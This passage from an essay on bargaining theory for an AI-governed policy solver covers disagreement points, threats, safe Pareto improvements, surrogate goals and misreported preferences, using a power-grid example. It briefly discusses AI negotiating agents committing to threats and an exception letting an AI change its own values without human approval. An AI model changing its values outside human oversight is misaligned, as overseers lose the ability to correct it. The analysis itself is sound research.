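| One party, drawn at random, decides alone | (6, 2.5) | (7.13, 3.25) |

**The status-quo trajectory** is the baseline in the reports that Dalrymple's stakeholders read before they vote. It favours whoever is already doing well and expects to do better, such as a company with a technical lead. Forecasters would have to estimate it with the world model, and nobody could check the estimate if the talks succeeded. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, proposed using whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down as the disagreement point, and then ran into the same difficulty. The commenter suggested assuming that some talks will fail and using their results as data. That could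 work for the grid, which might have a new bargain every year, but hardly for a system that a coalition deploys once for the whole world.

If each party measures its gains by its own model, as Dalrymple proposed, optimism about life without a deal is an advantage. Too much of it prevents a deal altogether. Suppose the operator expects 8 from the status quo and the households expect 3. With the households at 3, the operator can get at most 7.5, so no policy or lottery satisfies both. (A party could also lie about its fallback, which is a problem of misreported preferences.)

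**A continued race** is the status quo for people who think AI developers are heading for a catastrophe. In the grid example, the operator and its rivals might keep installing AI controllers with less and less testing. The table assumes that a lasting collapse of the grid is worth −60 to each side and that the race is otherwise worth 0. Estimating this baseline requires a probability for an unprecedented event, and informed people's estimates of such probabilities differ by large factors. If the probability doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the households lose all they had left.

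**No deployment** means that nobody runs the system and life goes on roughly as it does now. This baseline favors parties who can easily do without the AI over those who need it badly, such as patients hoping for a new treatment. It is probably the easiest baseline to estimate because people have lived in such a world and kept statistics about it. The parties can still disagree about long-run trends, but they should disagree less than they would about a race. However, the baseline may describe something that would never happen. If the operator could get 7 by going ahead alone, it has no reason to accept Q, which gives it 6, however fair Q looks relative to (0, 0).

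**A guaranteed minimum** favours the parties with the worst real prospects. Whoever writes the rule chooses the level, so nobody has to predict it, but somebody still has to judge which policies reach it. The parties' models may differ on this, so a policy that preserves everyone's standard of living on the operator's forecast may not do so on the households'. If the minimums are too high, no policy will meet them all. For example, the grid can't give the operator 7 and the households 4.

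A designer also has to decide how the solver uses a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the operator's real fallback is 4 and the rule guarantees the households 3. If the solver only excludes outcomes below the minimum, the result is (7.5, 3). If it measures the households' gains from 3, the result is (6, 4). In the second case the guarantee also has to hold when the talks fail, so somebody must be able to fund it.

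**A random dictator** was the baseline in Dalrymple's prototype code. On this grid the operator would choose P and the households would choose R, so an even chance of each is worth 6 to the operator and 2.5 to the households. The solver can calculate this baseline from the stated desiderata and the candidate policies, without forecasting what would happen if there were no deal. The baseline favours a party that gains a lot from getting its own way and suffers little when others get theirs.

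Different estimates can do serious harm here. Suppose the households think P would cause blackouts and is worth −10 to them instead of 0. Their fallback drops to −2.5, and by their own estimate the Nash outcome moves from (7.13, 3.25) to about (7.39, 0.75). They get less because they are more afraid of what the operator would do. If the baseline is no deployment, the solution stays at Q despite this fear.

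### When both sides expect disaster

The fear of catastrophe that Dalrymple counted on makes agreement easier, but it also changes which agreement Nash's solution picks. From the disagreement point (−24, −24), Q gives the operator a gain of 30 and the households a gain of 28, while P gives them 36 and 24. Moving from Q to P raises the operator's gain by 20 per cent and reduces the households' by 14 per cent, so the product of the gains rises from 840 to 864. When every outcome is an enormous improvement on disaster, one unit of utility is about the same small percentage of each party's gain, so the agreement with the largest product has close to the largest sum.

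The households accept P because it is worth 24 more to them than the disaster. But P gives them 0, the same as they would have had if nobody had deployed anything. A coalition could therefore truthfully report that every member gained from its AI policy, even if one member was no better off than it would have been without the AI.

The sum also gives less weight to whichever party fears the disaster more. As the disagreement point gets worse, Nash's solution comes to weight each party's utility in inverse proportion to its expected loss. Suppose the households put the chance of collapse at 40 per cent and the operator puts it at 5 per cent. The disagreement point is then (−3, −24) and the outcome is P. If the two estimates are swapped, the outcome is Q, and if the households then lower theirs to zero, it is (3, 4.5). Under this baseline, a plan meant to reward taking the risk seriously would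 make the most worried party concede the most.

Other bargaining solutions react less strongly than Nash's to a worse disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is about (8.36, 2.42) with a disagreement point of (−12, −12) and about (8.60, 2.26) with (−24, −24), and it approaches (9, 2) as the disagreement point worsens further. The egalitarian solution stays at (4.29, 4.29) as long as both sides expect equal losses on a common scale. If the parties are likely to see the status quo as catastrophic, the stronger reaction of Nash's solution is a serious argument against combining it with a realistic baseline.

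The baseline doesn't need to be realistic in that case. Two parties who both expect disaster without a deal would accept anything on the edge from P to R. The designer can measure gains from a baseline of no deployment and choose Q, and neither side will want to leave if leaving means the race. The worse the real fallback is for everyone, the more room the designer has to choose a fairer artificial one. The designer has much less freedom when one party has a good alternative, because a baseline that ignores that alternative may offer the party too little to keep it in the negotiations.

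### Nash's threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to disputes in which the parties can make threats. As in Nash's 1950 RAND version of the paper, he reached the solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The model has three stages:

1. Each party commits itself to a threat, an action it will take if there is no agreement.
2. Each party learns the other's threat and then states a demand.
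3. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. If not, both carry out their threats.

The demands alone don't determine the division, because any efficient division can be an equilibrium. If each side expects the other to insist on its share, neither gains by asking for more or less. Nash argued for the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get if the threats were carried out. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives this choice a firmer basis by formalising a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. The parties foresee how the bargaining will end, so they choose their threats for the effect on the final deal.

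In the grid example, the operator might commit to shutting down part of the existing network if the talks fail. The shutdown would cost the operator 1 and the households 3, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −3). The Nash outcome moves from (6, 4) to about (7.75, 2.83). The operator gains 1.75 from a threat that it never carries out and would regret having to carry out.

The earlier formulas imply that, as long as the outcome stays between P and Q, the operator wants 2a − 3b to be as large as possible and the households want it as small as possible. Their interests in the threat stage are therefore exactly opposed, even though both want a deal. The operator will sacrifice up to 1.5 units of its own utility for each unit of harm it can threaten to do to the households.

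Suppose the households reply by threatening to stop paying their bills, which would make them lose 1 more and the operator 3 more. The disagreement point becomes (−4, −4), and the outcome is (7, 3.33). The households recover half a unit, but the two threats don't cancel out, because equal losses push Nash's solution towards the largest sum. Both sides would also lose more from a breakdown.

The threat game can leave a party worse off than if it had never bargained. Treutlein gives an example in which each player gets 3 by acting alone in its own interest. The second player also has an action that would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. With that action as a threat, the bargain gives the second player 4.75 and the first only 2.5. (Treutlein reports these as gains over the threat point, 2.75 for the second player and 5.5 for the first.) Both gains in Nash's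 product are positive, but the first player gets 0.5 less than it would have without bargaining.

Two of Nash's 1953 axioms, as Treutlein restates them, concern threats. The first is that removing some of a party's possible threats must never improve the outcome for that party. The second is that, for any given party, there must be some way to limit both parties to a single threat each without improving that party's outcome. Most proposals for resisting threats have to give up the first axiom, even though it sounds harmless.

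Treutlein has two objections to using the threat point as the disagreement point. First, Nash assumes that a party can commit to an action it won't want to take when the time comes, and people often can't make such a commitment credible. Second, Treutlein thinks that a rational party should refuse to give in to coercion, in which case the threat shouldn't determine the disagreement point. He adds that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on what one takes as the default, so a party needs a baseline to know what to refuse.

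The objection about credibility may be weaker for AI systems than for people. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni considers AI agents that can prove to each other what they will demand and what they will do if the talks fail. They can also bind themselves beforehand to rules for deciding these things, for instance by handing over to a successor with certain values. One of his examples is bargaining over how to divide computing power among stakeholders. Unlike Nash, he does not assume that the agents end up in equilibrium, so two of them may bind themselves to incompatible demands and then carry out their threats.

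Repeated dealings also make threats more credible. Abreu and Pearce study two parties who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter. Stakeholders who renew an AI policy every few weeks would be in a similar position. This is a reason for the OAA to be careful about using the status-quo trajectory as a baseline. An accurate forecast of that trajectory has to include whatever the stakeholders have committed to do if the talks fail, and a solver that uses the forecast will reward them for making those commitments.

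### Pricing threats

The economist Ehud Kalai and the computer scientist Adam Kalai proposed the *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, for parties who can pay each other. It splits a dispute into two parts. In the cooperative part, the parties choose whatever produces the largest total and divide it equally. In the competitive part, they work out the result of a hypothetical contest where each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and the loser pays the winner half the difference.

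If the utilities in the grid example were sums of money, P would give the largest total, 12. Without threats, the difference in the imaginary fight is 0, so the operator runs P and pays the households 6. If the operator can threaten to shut down part of the network, it gets −1 in the fight and the households get −3. The operator is 2 ahead, so it keeps 7 and pays 5. Nobody carries out the threat, and there is always one answer, which the parties can calculate without haggling. However, the method requires a common currency, so it gives up independence of utility scale.

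Diffractor objects that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If a party gains a costless action that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles that party to $500. Stakeholders would have good reason to spend money developing threats they never intend to carry out, and that money would be wasted even if every bargain ended peacefully.

Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more possible actions should never reduce a party's payoff, which is close to Nash's condition on taking threats away. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel, through no fault of his own, does well because a sensible opponent swerves. If he gains the ability to steer, his opponent can reasonably demand that he swerve some of the time. On this view, people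 may have to make concessions to someone who can't do otherwise, but it doesn't follow that they owe the same to someone who could choose not to hurt them.

### Fallbacks that a party would really choose

Diffractor instead proposes counting only fallbacks that each party would want to carry out. The disagreement point has to be an equilibrium, in which each party's action would be the best reply to the other's if the talks failed. The operator's threat fails this test because, once there is no deal to influence, the operator prefers 0 to −1 and would leave the network running. The disagreement point therefore returns to (0, 0) and the outcome to Q.

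Diffractor prefers *correlated equilibria*, in which the parties can respond to a shared random signal, as drivers do to a traffic light. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Computers can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute.

Most games have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to pick a fair one. If one equilibrium gives the two parties (4, 0) and another gives them (0, 4), they have to bargain over the baseline before bargaining over the policy. With more than two parties, it is also unclear how much a group could get by itself, since that depends on whether everyone else cooperates, fights or acts separately. Diffractor calls the proposal fairly unsatisfying and presents the question as open.

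A commenter also objected that if only sincere threats count, a party gains by becoming sincere. If an operator built an AI negotiator that really wanted to cut people off, the operator would pass the equilibrium test and get the concession. Designers can choose an AI system's preferences more easily than people can change their own. The commenter didn't think the objection was very strong, because the scheme doesn't generally reward honesty about preferences anyway.

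Treutlein suggests another fallback that excludes threats. Each party gets the best payoff it could secure if the others made the Pareto-optimal choices that were worst for it. The others, alone or in groups, may ignore its interests, but they may not waste utility just to hurt it. Shutting down part of the network would be excluded because it leaves both the operator and the households worse off. Treutlein designed this fallback partly to stop subgroups from leaving the agreement. A party could still get less than it would if everyone acted separately, because two of the others might cooperate in a way that harms it.

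### Fixing the fallback in advance

A simpler remedy is to fix the fallback by rule before bargaining begins. The fallback can be no deployment, a guaranteed minimum or a random dictator, as long as it does not depend on what the parties later threaten to do. If the rule sets the fallback for the grid at (0, 0), the operator's threat does not affect the solver, and the solution remains Q.

The operator could still threaten to reject Q and walk away, but it would have to choose between 6 and −1. The rule should survive if the operator believes the others won't reopen it. It is less likely to survive if the operator can get more than 6 without them, and a rule can't change that. Whoever enforces the procedure must be able to keep such a party in or persuade the others to go on without it.

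If the baseline is the state of the world on a future date, every party has a reason to improve its position before then, for example by hoarding chips or seizing disputed territory. A past date avoids this but preserves whatever advantages the parties had then. Each baseline in the table favours a different party, so the stakeholders may fight as hard over the baseline as they would have over the policy. Choosing the baseline before anyone knows which policies will be available would probably help, because the parties would find it harder to tell which baseline suited them.

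### Safe Pareto improvements

All of these remedies change who gets what, so a party with strong threats has reason to resist them. A *safe Pareto improvement* is meant to make failed bargaining less destructive without changing any party's bargaining power. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who delegate a negotiation to agents. It changes how the agents bargain in a way that makes nobody worse off, whatever strategies the agents were going to use.

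Two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. This would give each the same prospects without the deaths. The agreement requires them to have the same estimate of how likely each is to win. If one proposes odds based on its own forecast and the other insists on an even chance, they must bargain over the odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

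*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's source code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen when each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give in.

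The remedy is for each assistant to run a *renegotiation program*, which works as follows:

1. It reads the other program. If the other is not willing to renegotiate, it follows its original strategy.
2. If the other is willing, it calculates what the two original strategies would produce together.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway.

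Here both programs could propose slot 3 whenever the original demands clash. Each principal then gets 1 instead of 0. The assistants still make the same demands, so neither gives up any bargaining power.

It is hard to show that each agent would want to run such a program, since it might fear that its willingness to compromise would encourage the other to demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that an agent never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to the *Pareto meet minimum*, the point where each party gets the lowest payoff it would have in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling example, slot 3 gives each party this payoff, which is 1. A stubborn opponent gets no more there than if it had fully given in, so the offer gives it no reason to be stubborn. The agents can't be guaranteed more than this, because agents with some beliefs will fail to improve on the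 point.

On the grid, each side's lowest Pareto-optimal payoff is 0, which the operator gets at R and the households get at P. If the operator demanded 9, the households refused to accept less than 4, and the operator had committed to its threat, the payoffs would be (−1, −3). Renegotiation would raise them to at least (0, 0), and the gain would be much larger if a breakdown were worth (−24, −24). Renegotiation doesn't make the deal fair, though, because households that give in to the threat before the talks break down still get 2.83 instead of 4.

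The result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, requires that the agents commit independently of each other, that everyone is certain the commitments are binding, and that no agent believes others will bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate. The agents must also know each other's options and payoffs, although the researchers think they could easily relax this condition. These requirements are demanding for governments but more plausible for AI agents acting on their behalf, provided each side lets the other inspect its agent.

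In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026, DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that safe Pareto improvements avoid a weakness of Nash's and other bargaining solutions, because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. He also describes how commitments could go wrong. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either can see that the other has done the same. A clause that withdraws the demand if the two conflict may not help, since an AI that would back down gives the other a reason to ask for more.

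Another method in the agenda is a *surrogate goal*. The households could give their negotiating agent a strong new dislike of something harmless, such as the deletion of a certain file. The agent would give in to a threat against the file exactly as often as to a threat of blackouts. If the operator slightly prefers deleting the file to shutting down the network, it will threaten the file. The households concede as much as before, but if the talks fail, they lose a file instead of their electricity. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, using methods such as prompting and fine-tuning.

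Protection of this kind could encourage recklessness. A party that knows a breakdown will do little harm may demand more, much as an insured driver may take less care. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that would prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. *Foreknowledge independence* is stricter in one respect, because it requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent with that foreknowledge. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

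DiGiovanni suspects that a surrogate goal works only if the agent adopts it before making other commitments. An agent that already has the goal has something to lose from threats against it, and will keep its demands moderate. Someone who sets the demands first, knowing that later threats will fall on a harmless target, may set them too high. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. Banning an AI from changing its values without human approval is a sensible safety measure, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to give approval. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for that case, but safety researchers may well be reluctant to let an AI decide for itself that the exception applies.

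For an OAA-style solver, the Pareto meet minimum could also serve as the disagreement point. Macé and colleagues note that a later solution of Diffractor's uses it this way, although that solution leaves open how the parties would all come to adopt it. On the grid, the minimum is (0, 0) whatever the operator threatens to do to the network, and Nash's solution from there is Q. But the minimum depends on which policies count as feasible. Suppose the operator adds a candidate worth 13 to itself and −10 to the households. This policy is Pareto-optimal, because nothing else gives the operator as much, so the households' minimum falls to −10 and Nash's solution moves to P, which gives them 0. The operator would get everything it wanted by adding a policy that the solver would never select.

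## Theory of misreported preferences

A bargaining solver relies on the preferences that stakeholders report, and a stakeholder who understands the solver can often get a better deal by misreporting its own. The OAA's verification program doesn't prevent this, because it can prove that a policy meets the stated desiderata but not that stakeholders stated them truthfully. Economists call a procedure *strategy-proof*, or truthful, if no party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Nash's solution is not strategy-proof, and strategy-proof procedures have serious drawbacks.

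### False reports on the grid

A stakeholder can misstate its utilities, its fallback or its beliefs about how the world works. It could also register one interest as several stakeholders, which is a matter of bargaining power. In the second grid example, policies P, Q and R give the operator (A) and the households (B) utilities of (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5). If both report honestly and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution is Q.

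Suppose the operator reports that Q is worth only 3 to it. On the reported numbers, a lottery that picks P with probability 1/3 and Q with probability 2/3 is worth 6 to the operator and 2.67 to the households. The product of these utilities is 16, compared with 12 for Q, so the solver picks the lottery. The operator's true utility rises from 6 to 8, and the households' falls from 4 to about 2.67. The operator ranks the policies truthfully and lies only about how close Q comes to P, so nobody could catch it by observing which policy it prefers.

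The operator can produce the same lottery by falsely claiming that it has a contract worth 4 if the talks fail, just as it could with a real contract. Claiming a fallback of 8 would bring it 10, whereas misstating the value of Q can bring it at most about 8.25. But a false claim about a contract is easier to check, because an auditor can ask to see the contract but can't inspect how much a company would dislike a compromise.

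In Dalrymple's later version of the scheme, each stakeholder measures its gains by its own world model, so the operator could get the same result without lying about its values. It could truthfully say that it wants profit and then submit a forecast that exaggerates the cost of Q's spare capacity. If the forecast lowers Q's value to 3, the solver again picks the lottery. The real costs would eventually show that the forecast was exaggerated, but perhaps only years after the deal.

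| Reports | Deal | Operator's true utility | Households' true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Q | 6 | 4 |
| Operator values Q at 3 | P 1/3, Q 2/3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Operator claims a fallback of 4 | P 1/3, Q 2/3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Operator values Q at 2 | P 1/2, R 1/2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Operator values Q at 3, households value P at −8 | Q | 6 | 4 |
| Operator claims a fallback of 8, households claim 3 | None | 0 | 0 |

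The operator gains nothing from its lie if it lies too much. If it reports a value below 2.4 for Q, some lottery between P and R looks better than Q for both sides, so the solver drops Q and the households lose 1.5. To stay above 2.4, the operator has to know roughly what the households reported, so keeping reports secret until everyone has submitted would make lying riskier.

The households can protect themselves by misreporting too. If they falsely value P at −8, the solver returns to Q. This doesn't hurt them if the operator is honest, because the solver chooses Q in that case too. But the operator can respond by reporting a slightly lower value for Q, and the households by reporting a slightly lower value for P. Exaggerating fallbacks is more dangerous, because if both sides do it, there can easily be no deal that satisfies both claims.

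The best misreport also depends on the disagreement point. When the disagreement point is a random dictator, the households gain by understating how bad P is for them. If they report a value of 2 for P instead of their true value of 0, their utility at the disagreement point appears to rise from 2.5 to 3.5, and their true utility from the deal rises from 3.25 to 3.5.

### Why it can pay to look less cautious

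By reporting a value of 3 for Q, the operator makes itself look more willing to gamble than it is. It is actually indifferent between Q and a fair coin toss between P and R, but it claims to be indifferent between Q and a one-in-four chance of P, with R otherwise.

Under both Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party to two-party bargaining does worse if it is more cautious, as the tariff example showed. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, credits the general result to a 1981 paper by Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler, which compares opponents who rank the outcomes in the same way. A cautious party gets most of its utility from the first part of what it receives. Taking away the rest reduces its gain by only a small percentage, so a rule that maximises the product of gains tends to give the rest to the other party. A party therefore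 has an incentive to claim to be less cautious than it is.

That advice assumes the parties are bargaining over riskless outcomes, such as shares of a sum of money. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed that the advice can fail when a deal may be a lottery. They explain that if one of the prizes would leave a party worse off than no agreement, a more cautious party needs better terms to make up for the risk.

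For example, suppose the real fallbacks in the grid are worth 4 to the operator and 1 to the households. If everyone reports truthfully, the Nash solution is a lottery worth 7.25 to the operator and 3.17 to the households. It selects P about a fifth of the time, and P would leave the households worse off than no agreement. If the households exaggerate how bad P is for them by valuing it at −5, the solver chooses Q and they get 4. The households gain here by looking timid, although the operator gained in the earlier case by looking bold. Because the OAA's solver can choose lotteries over policies, its stakeholders would have reasons to lie in both directions.

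Incentives to misreport also depend on the form of the negotiations. The economist Martin Osborne analysed a simple model of negotiations in which the parties are unsure of each other's attitude to risk. He found that a party may want to appear more cautious than it is, contrary to the result for Nash's solution with riskless outcomes.

### When everybody distorts

The result is sometimes reasonable even when every party lies. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, examined how two parties divide a single good when each may claim to be cautious or neutral about risk but not fond of it. Whatever the other does, each party does best to claim that it is neutral, meaning that its utility is proportional to its share. Nash's solution then gives equal shares. The cautious candidate country in the tariff example, which got one third by being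 honest, would get one half by claiming proportional utility. Anyone who thinks it unfair to penalise caution should prefer this equal division to the honest outcome.

This depends heavily on the limit on claims. If P, Q and R would earn the operator 12, 6 and 0 million dollars, valuing Q at 3 would imply a fondness for gambling, so the rule would forbid that report. Outages and civil liberties don't come in amounts like money, so there may be no clear standard for deciding when a report about them is too bold.

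In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) allowed two parties dividing several goods to lie about their rankings as well as their attitudes to risk. One of the equilibria has the same result as a fair market in which each party starts with half of every good and they trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Each party claims to value the goods in proportion to their market prices, which prevents the other from obtaining anything it couldn't have bought in that market.

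An AI policy that applies to everyone is more like a public good than a set of goods to divide. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to parties who bargain over how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. If everyone strongly prefers having some of each good to going without one of them, the equilibria in which all parties report proportional utilities are efficient. These equilibria match a scheme in which each party pays its own price per unit and all want the same quantity at those prices. Kıbrıs also gives an equilibrium that wastes resources when that condition doesn't hold, but it involves an odd bargaining rule that switches abruptly from one party's favourite outcome to the other's.

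These results hold for every rule that is Pareto-optimal and leaves nobody below the disagreement point. In such equilibria, it therefore makes no difference whether the designer chose Nash's solution or the two-party Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The long dispute over their axioms matters only if the parties are fairly honest or misreport their preferences unskillfully.

Relying on this for AI policy would be rash. The parties have to reach the right equilibrium without knowing each other's preferences, and the games also have other equilibria, some inefficient. The parties in Kıbrıs's model can also compensate each other by changing who pays, whereas the operator and the households can choose only among three policies and lotteries over them.

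### Private information and the right to refuse

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make some waste unavoidable. In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows only its own valuation, the two valuations are statistically independent, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap. No procedure can guarantee all of the following: the parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more, honesty is each side's best policy if the other is honest, both take part willingly, and no outsider provides a subsidy. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4, and it loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

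A similar problem arises on the grid if the households think the operator is equally likely to have a contract worth 4 or no contract. The solver might try to give the operator the Nash outcome for its actual situation, which is 8 with a contract and 6 without. An operator with no contract would then claim to have one. The solver could remove the incentive to lie by making the talks fail one time in four whenever the operator claims a contract, even though both sides would want the deal. An operator without a contract would then expect 6 whether or not it claimed one. An operator with a contract would still report it, because it would expect 7, more than the 6 it would get by denying it.

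John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's solution to incomplete information in 1972. They treated each possible version of a party, called a *type*, almost as a separate bargainer. Their solution maximises the product of the types' gains, each raised to the power of that type's probability, considering only outcomes that the types could reach in equilibrium given what each knows. In the contract example, this gives both types of operator the same deal, worth about 7.37 to the operator and 3.09 to the households. An operator with no contract gets 1.37 more than under full information, without having to lie, just because it might have had a contract.

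Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on each side's right to refuse a deal. Under the OAA's weighted-majority vote, a minority loses that right, so a procedure that uses payments could in principle be efficient and also give each side a reason to report its preferences honestly. But the minority could then end up with a deal worse than its fallback.

### Withholding goods to make honesty pay

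Payments are the usual way to make honesty worthwhile, but governments and hospitals can't easily pay each other for their preferences. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, withhold some of the goods instead. Their benchmark is the *proportionally fair* allocation, which maximises the product of the parties' values and is therefore Nash's solution when no agreement means getting nothing. No truthful mechanism without payments can always produce this allocation, even with two parties and two goods. Their *partial allocation mechanism* comes close to it as follows:

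1. Compute the proportionally fair allocation from everyone's reports.
2. For each party, compute what the allocation would be if that party were absent.
3. Divide the product of the other parties' values in the first case by the same product in the second. The party keeps that fraction of its allocation, and the mechanism discards the rest.

A party can't gain by misreporting its preferences. Its final value is its value for its full allocation multiplied by the fraction it keeps. This equals the product of all the parties' values divided by a number that the party can't influence, because that number is calculated from the allocation that would be made without that party. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise this product, and therefore the party's final value.

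Suppose two parties want the same block of computing time. The proportionally fair allocation gives each of them half. Because either party would have the whole block if the other were absent, the mechanism gives each only half of that share, and half the block goes to waste. With three equal parties who want the same thing, each keeps 44 per cent of its fair share, and with ten, 39 per cent. The fraction never falls below 1/e, or about 37 per cent. If the parties want entirely different things, none reduces what the others can get, so the mechanism withholds nothing.

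These guarantees depend on bargaining weights. If one of two parties has nine times the other's weight, it keeps at least 77 per cent of its share, while the other may keep only 39 per cent of an already small share.

Large losses are partly unavoidable. Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of two parties more than 3/4 of its fair value, and the limit falls towards 1/2 as the number of parties grows. They get a better guarantee in the special case where many people compete for each good, as in Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens bid vouchers for shares in 1,491 firms. A related paper, *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012), aims for a high total value across the parties instead of protecting each of them. For two parties, it gives a truthful mechanism that always achieves at least 62 per cent of the maximum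 total.

### One policy for everybody

Partial allocation would remove the operator's incentive to lie in the grid example if the solver could penalise each side separately. Each side keeps a fraction of its payoff, equal to what the other side gets with it present divided by what the other side would get without it. Without the operator, the solver would choose R, worth 5 to the households. With the operator present, the households get 4, so the operator keeps 4/5 of its 6, or 4.8. The households' presence cuts the operator's payoff from 12 to 6, so they keep half of their 4, or 2. If the operator falsely reports that it values Q at 3, it gets the lottery worth 8 to it, but the households get 2.67 instead of 5. The operator then keeps only 53 per cent of 8, or about 4.27, which is less than the 4.8 it gets by telling the truth.

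But Cole and colleagues assume that each party cares only about its own bundle of goods. The operator and the households share one grid, so the solver can't give the operator four fifths of Q while giving the households half of it. Cancelling the whole policy with some probability doesn't help, because cancellation hurts both sides. The mechanism could work for divisible benefits that come with the policy, such as revenue or computing time, if stakeholders value those benefits more than what they could gain by lying about the policy itself.

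For an indivisible policy, the simplest truthful procedure is to let a randomly chosen party decide, because no party gains by naming a policy other than its favourite. On the grid, this gives the operator 6 and the households 2.5, which is better for both than the 4.8 and 2 from partial allocation. It is still much worse for the households than an honest compromise on Q, and with ten parties it might give each only a tenth of its maximum. A one-off draw that lets a single stakeholder choose the world's AI policy would also be very hard to defend. Dalrymple's prototype used the draw only as a fallback, but bargaining from that fallback reintroduces the incentive to lie, as when the households reported 2 for P.

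Stakeholders can divide the benefits of a policy more easily when it settles many questions instead of one. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, study groups that decide several public issues at once, so that a party can lose on some issues and win on others. In their model, maximising the product of utilities satisfies or approximates three relaxed standards of proportional fairness. This is a good reason to bundle decisions, but parties may still misreport which issues they care about.

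Honesty is easier to secure if the parties' preferences have a simple form. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) covers the division of a public budget when each party has an ideal division and judges any other by its total distance from that ideal. The paper presents a truthful mechanism that gives proportional shares when each party wants the whole budget spent on one purpose. Among truthful mechanisms with that property, it has the best possible guarantee for total welfare. Stakeholders could use a similar mechanism to divide an AI system's computing time between medicine and climate research, for example. The operator and the households don't have preferences of this form over P, Q and R.

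### Strategy-proof learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labelers compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and developers train the model to give the kind that labelers prefer. Labelers who disagree about how the model should behave are in a similar position to the OAA's stakeholders, although most RLHF methods are designed to maximise some total or average and have no disagreement point.

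*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one labeler can exploit a method that adds up labelers' reported scores. Suppose one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. One answer scores 0.5 on each quality, and a second scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both labelers report honestly, the first answer wins by 1 to 0.75. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity. The first answer's total then falls to 0.5, and the second answer wins. The first labeler gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other gets nothing.

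In the worst case, a single labeler who lies can destroy almost all the value of the trained policy. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem that, with many alternatives and unrestricted preferences, a strategy-proof rule must follow one particular voter, choose between two fixed alternatives, or randomise among rules of those kinds.

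One method leaves labelers a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic reading of the data. A labeler who is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, but with more labelers, each must make more comparisons.

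These guarantees assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently. That may be plausible for a chatbot's brevity and politeness, but it is much less plausible for the matters stakeholders bargain over. They need to bargain because the grid can't have both the cheapest power and the largest reserve.

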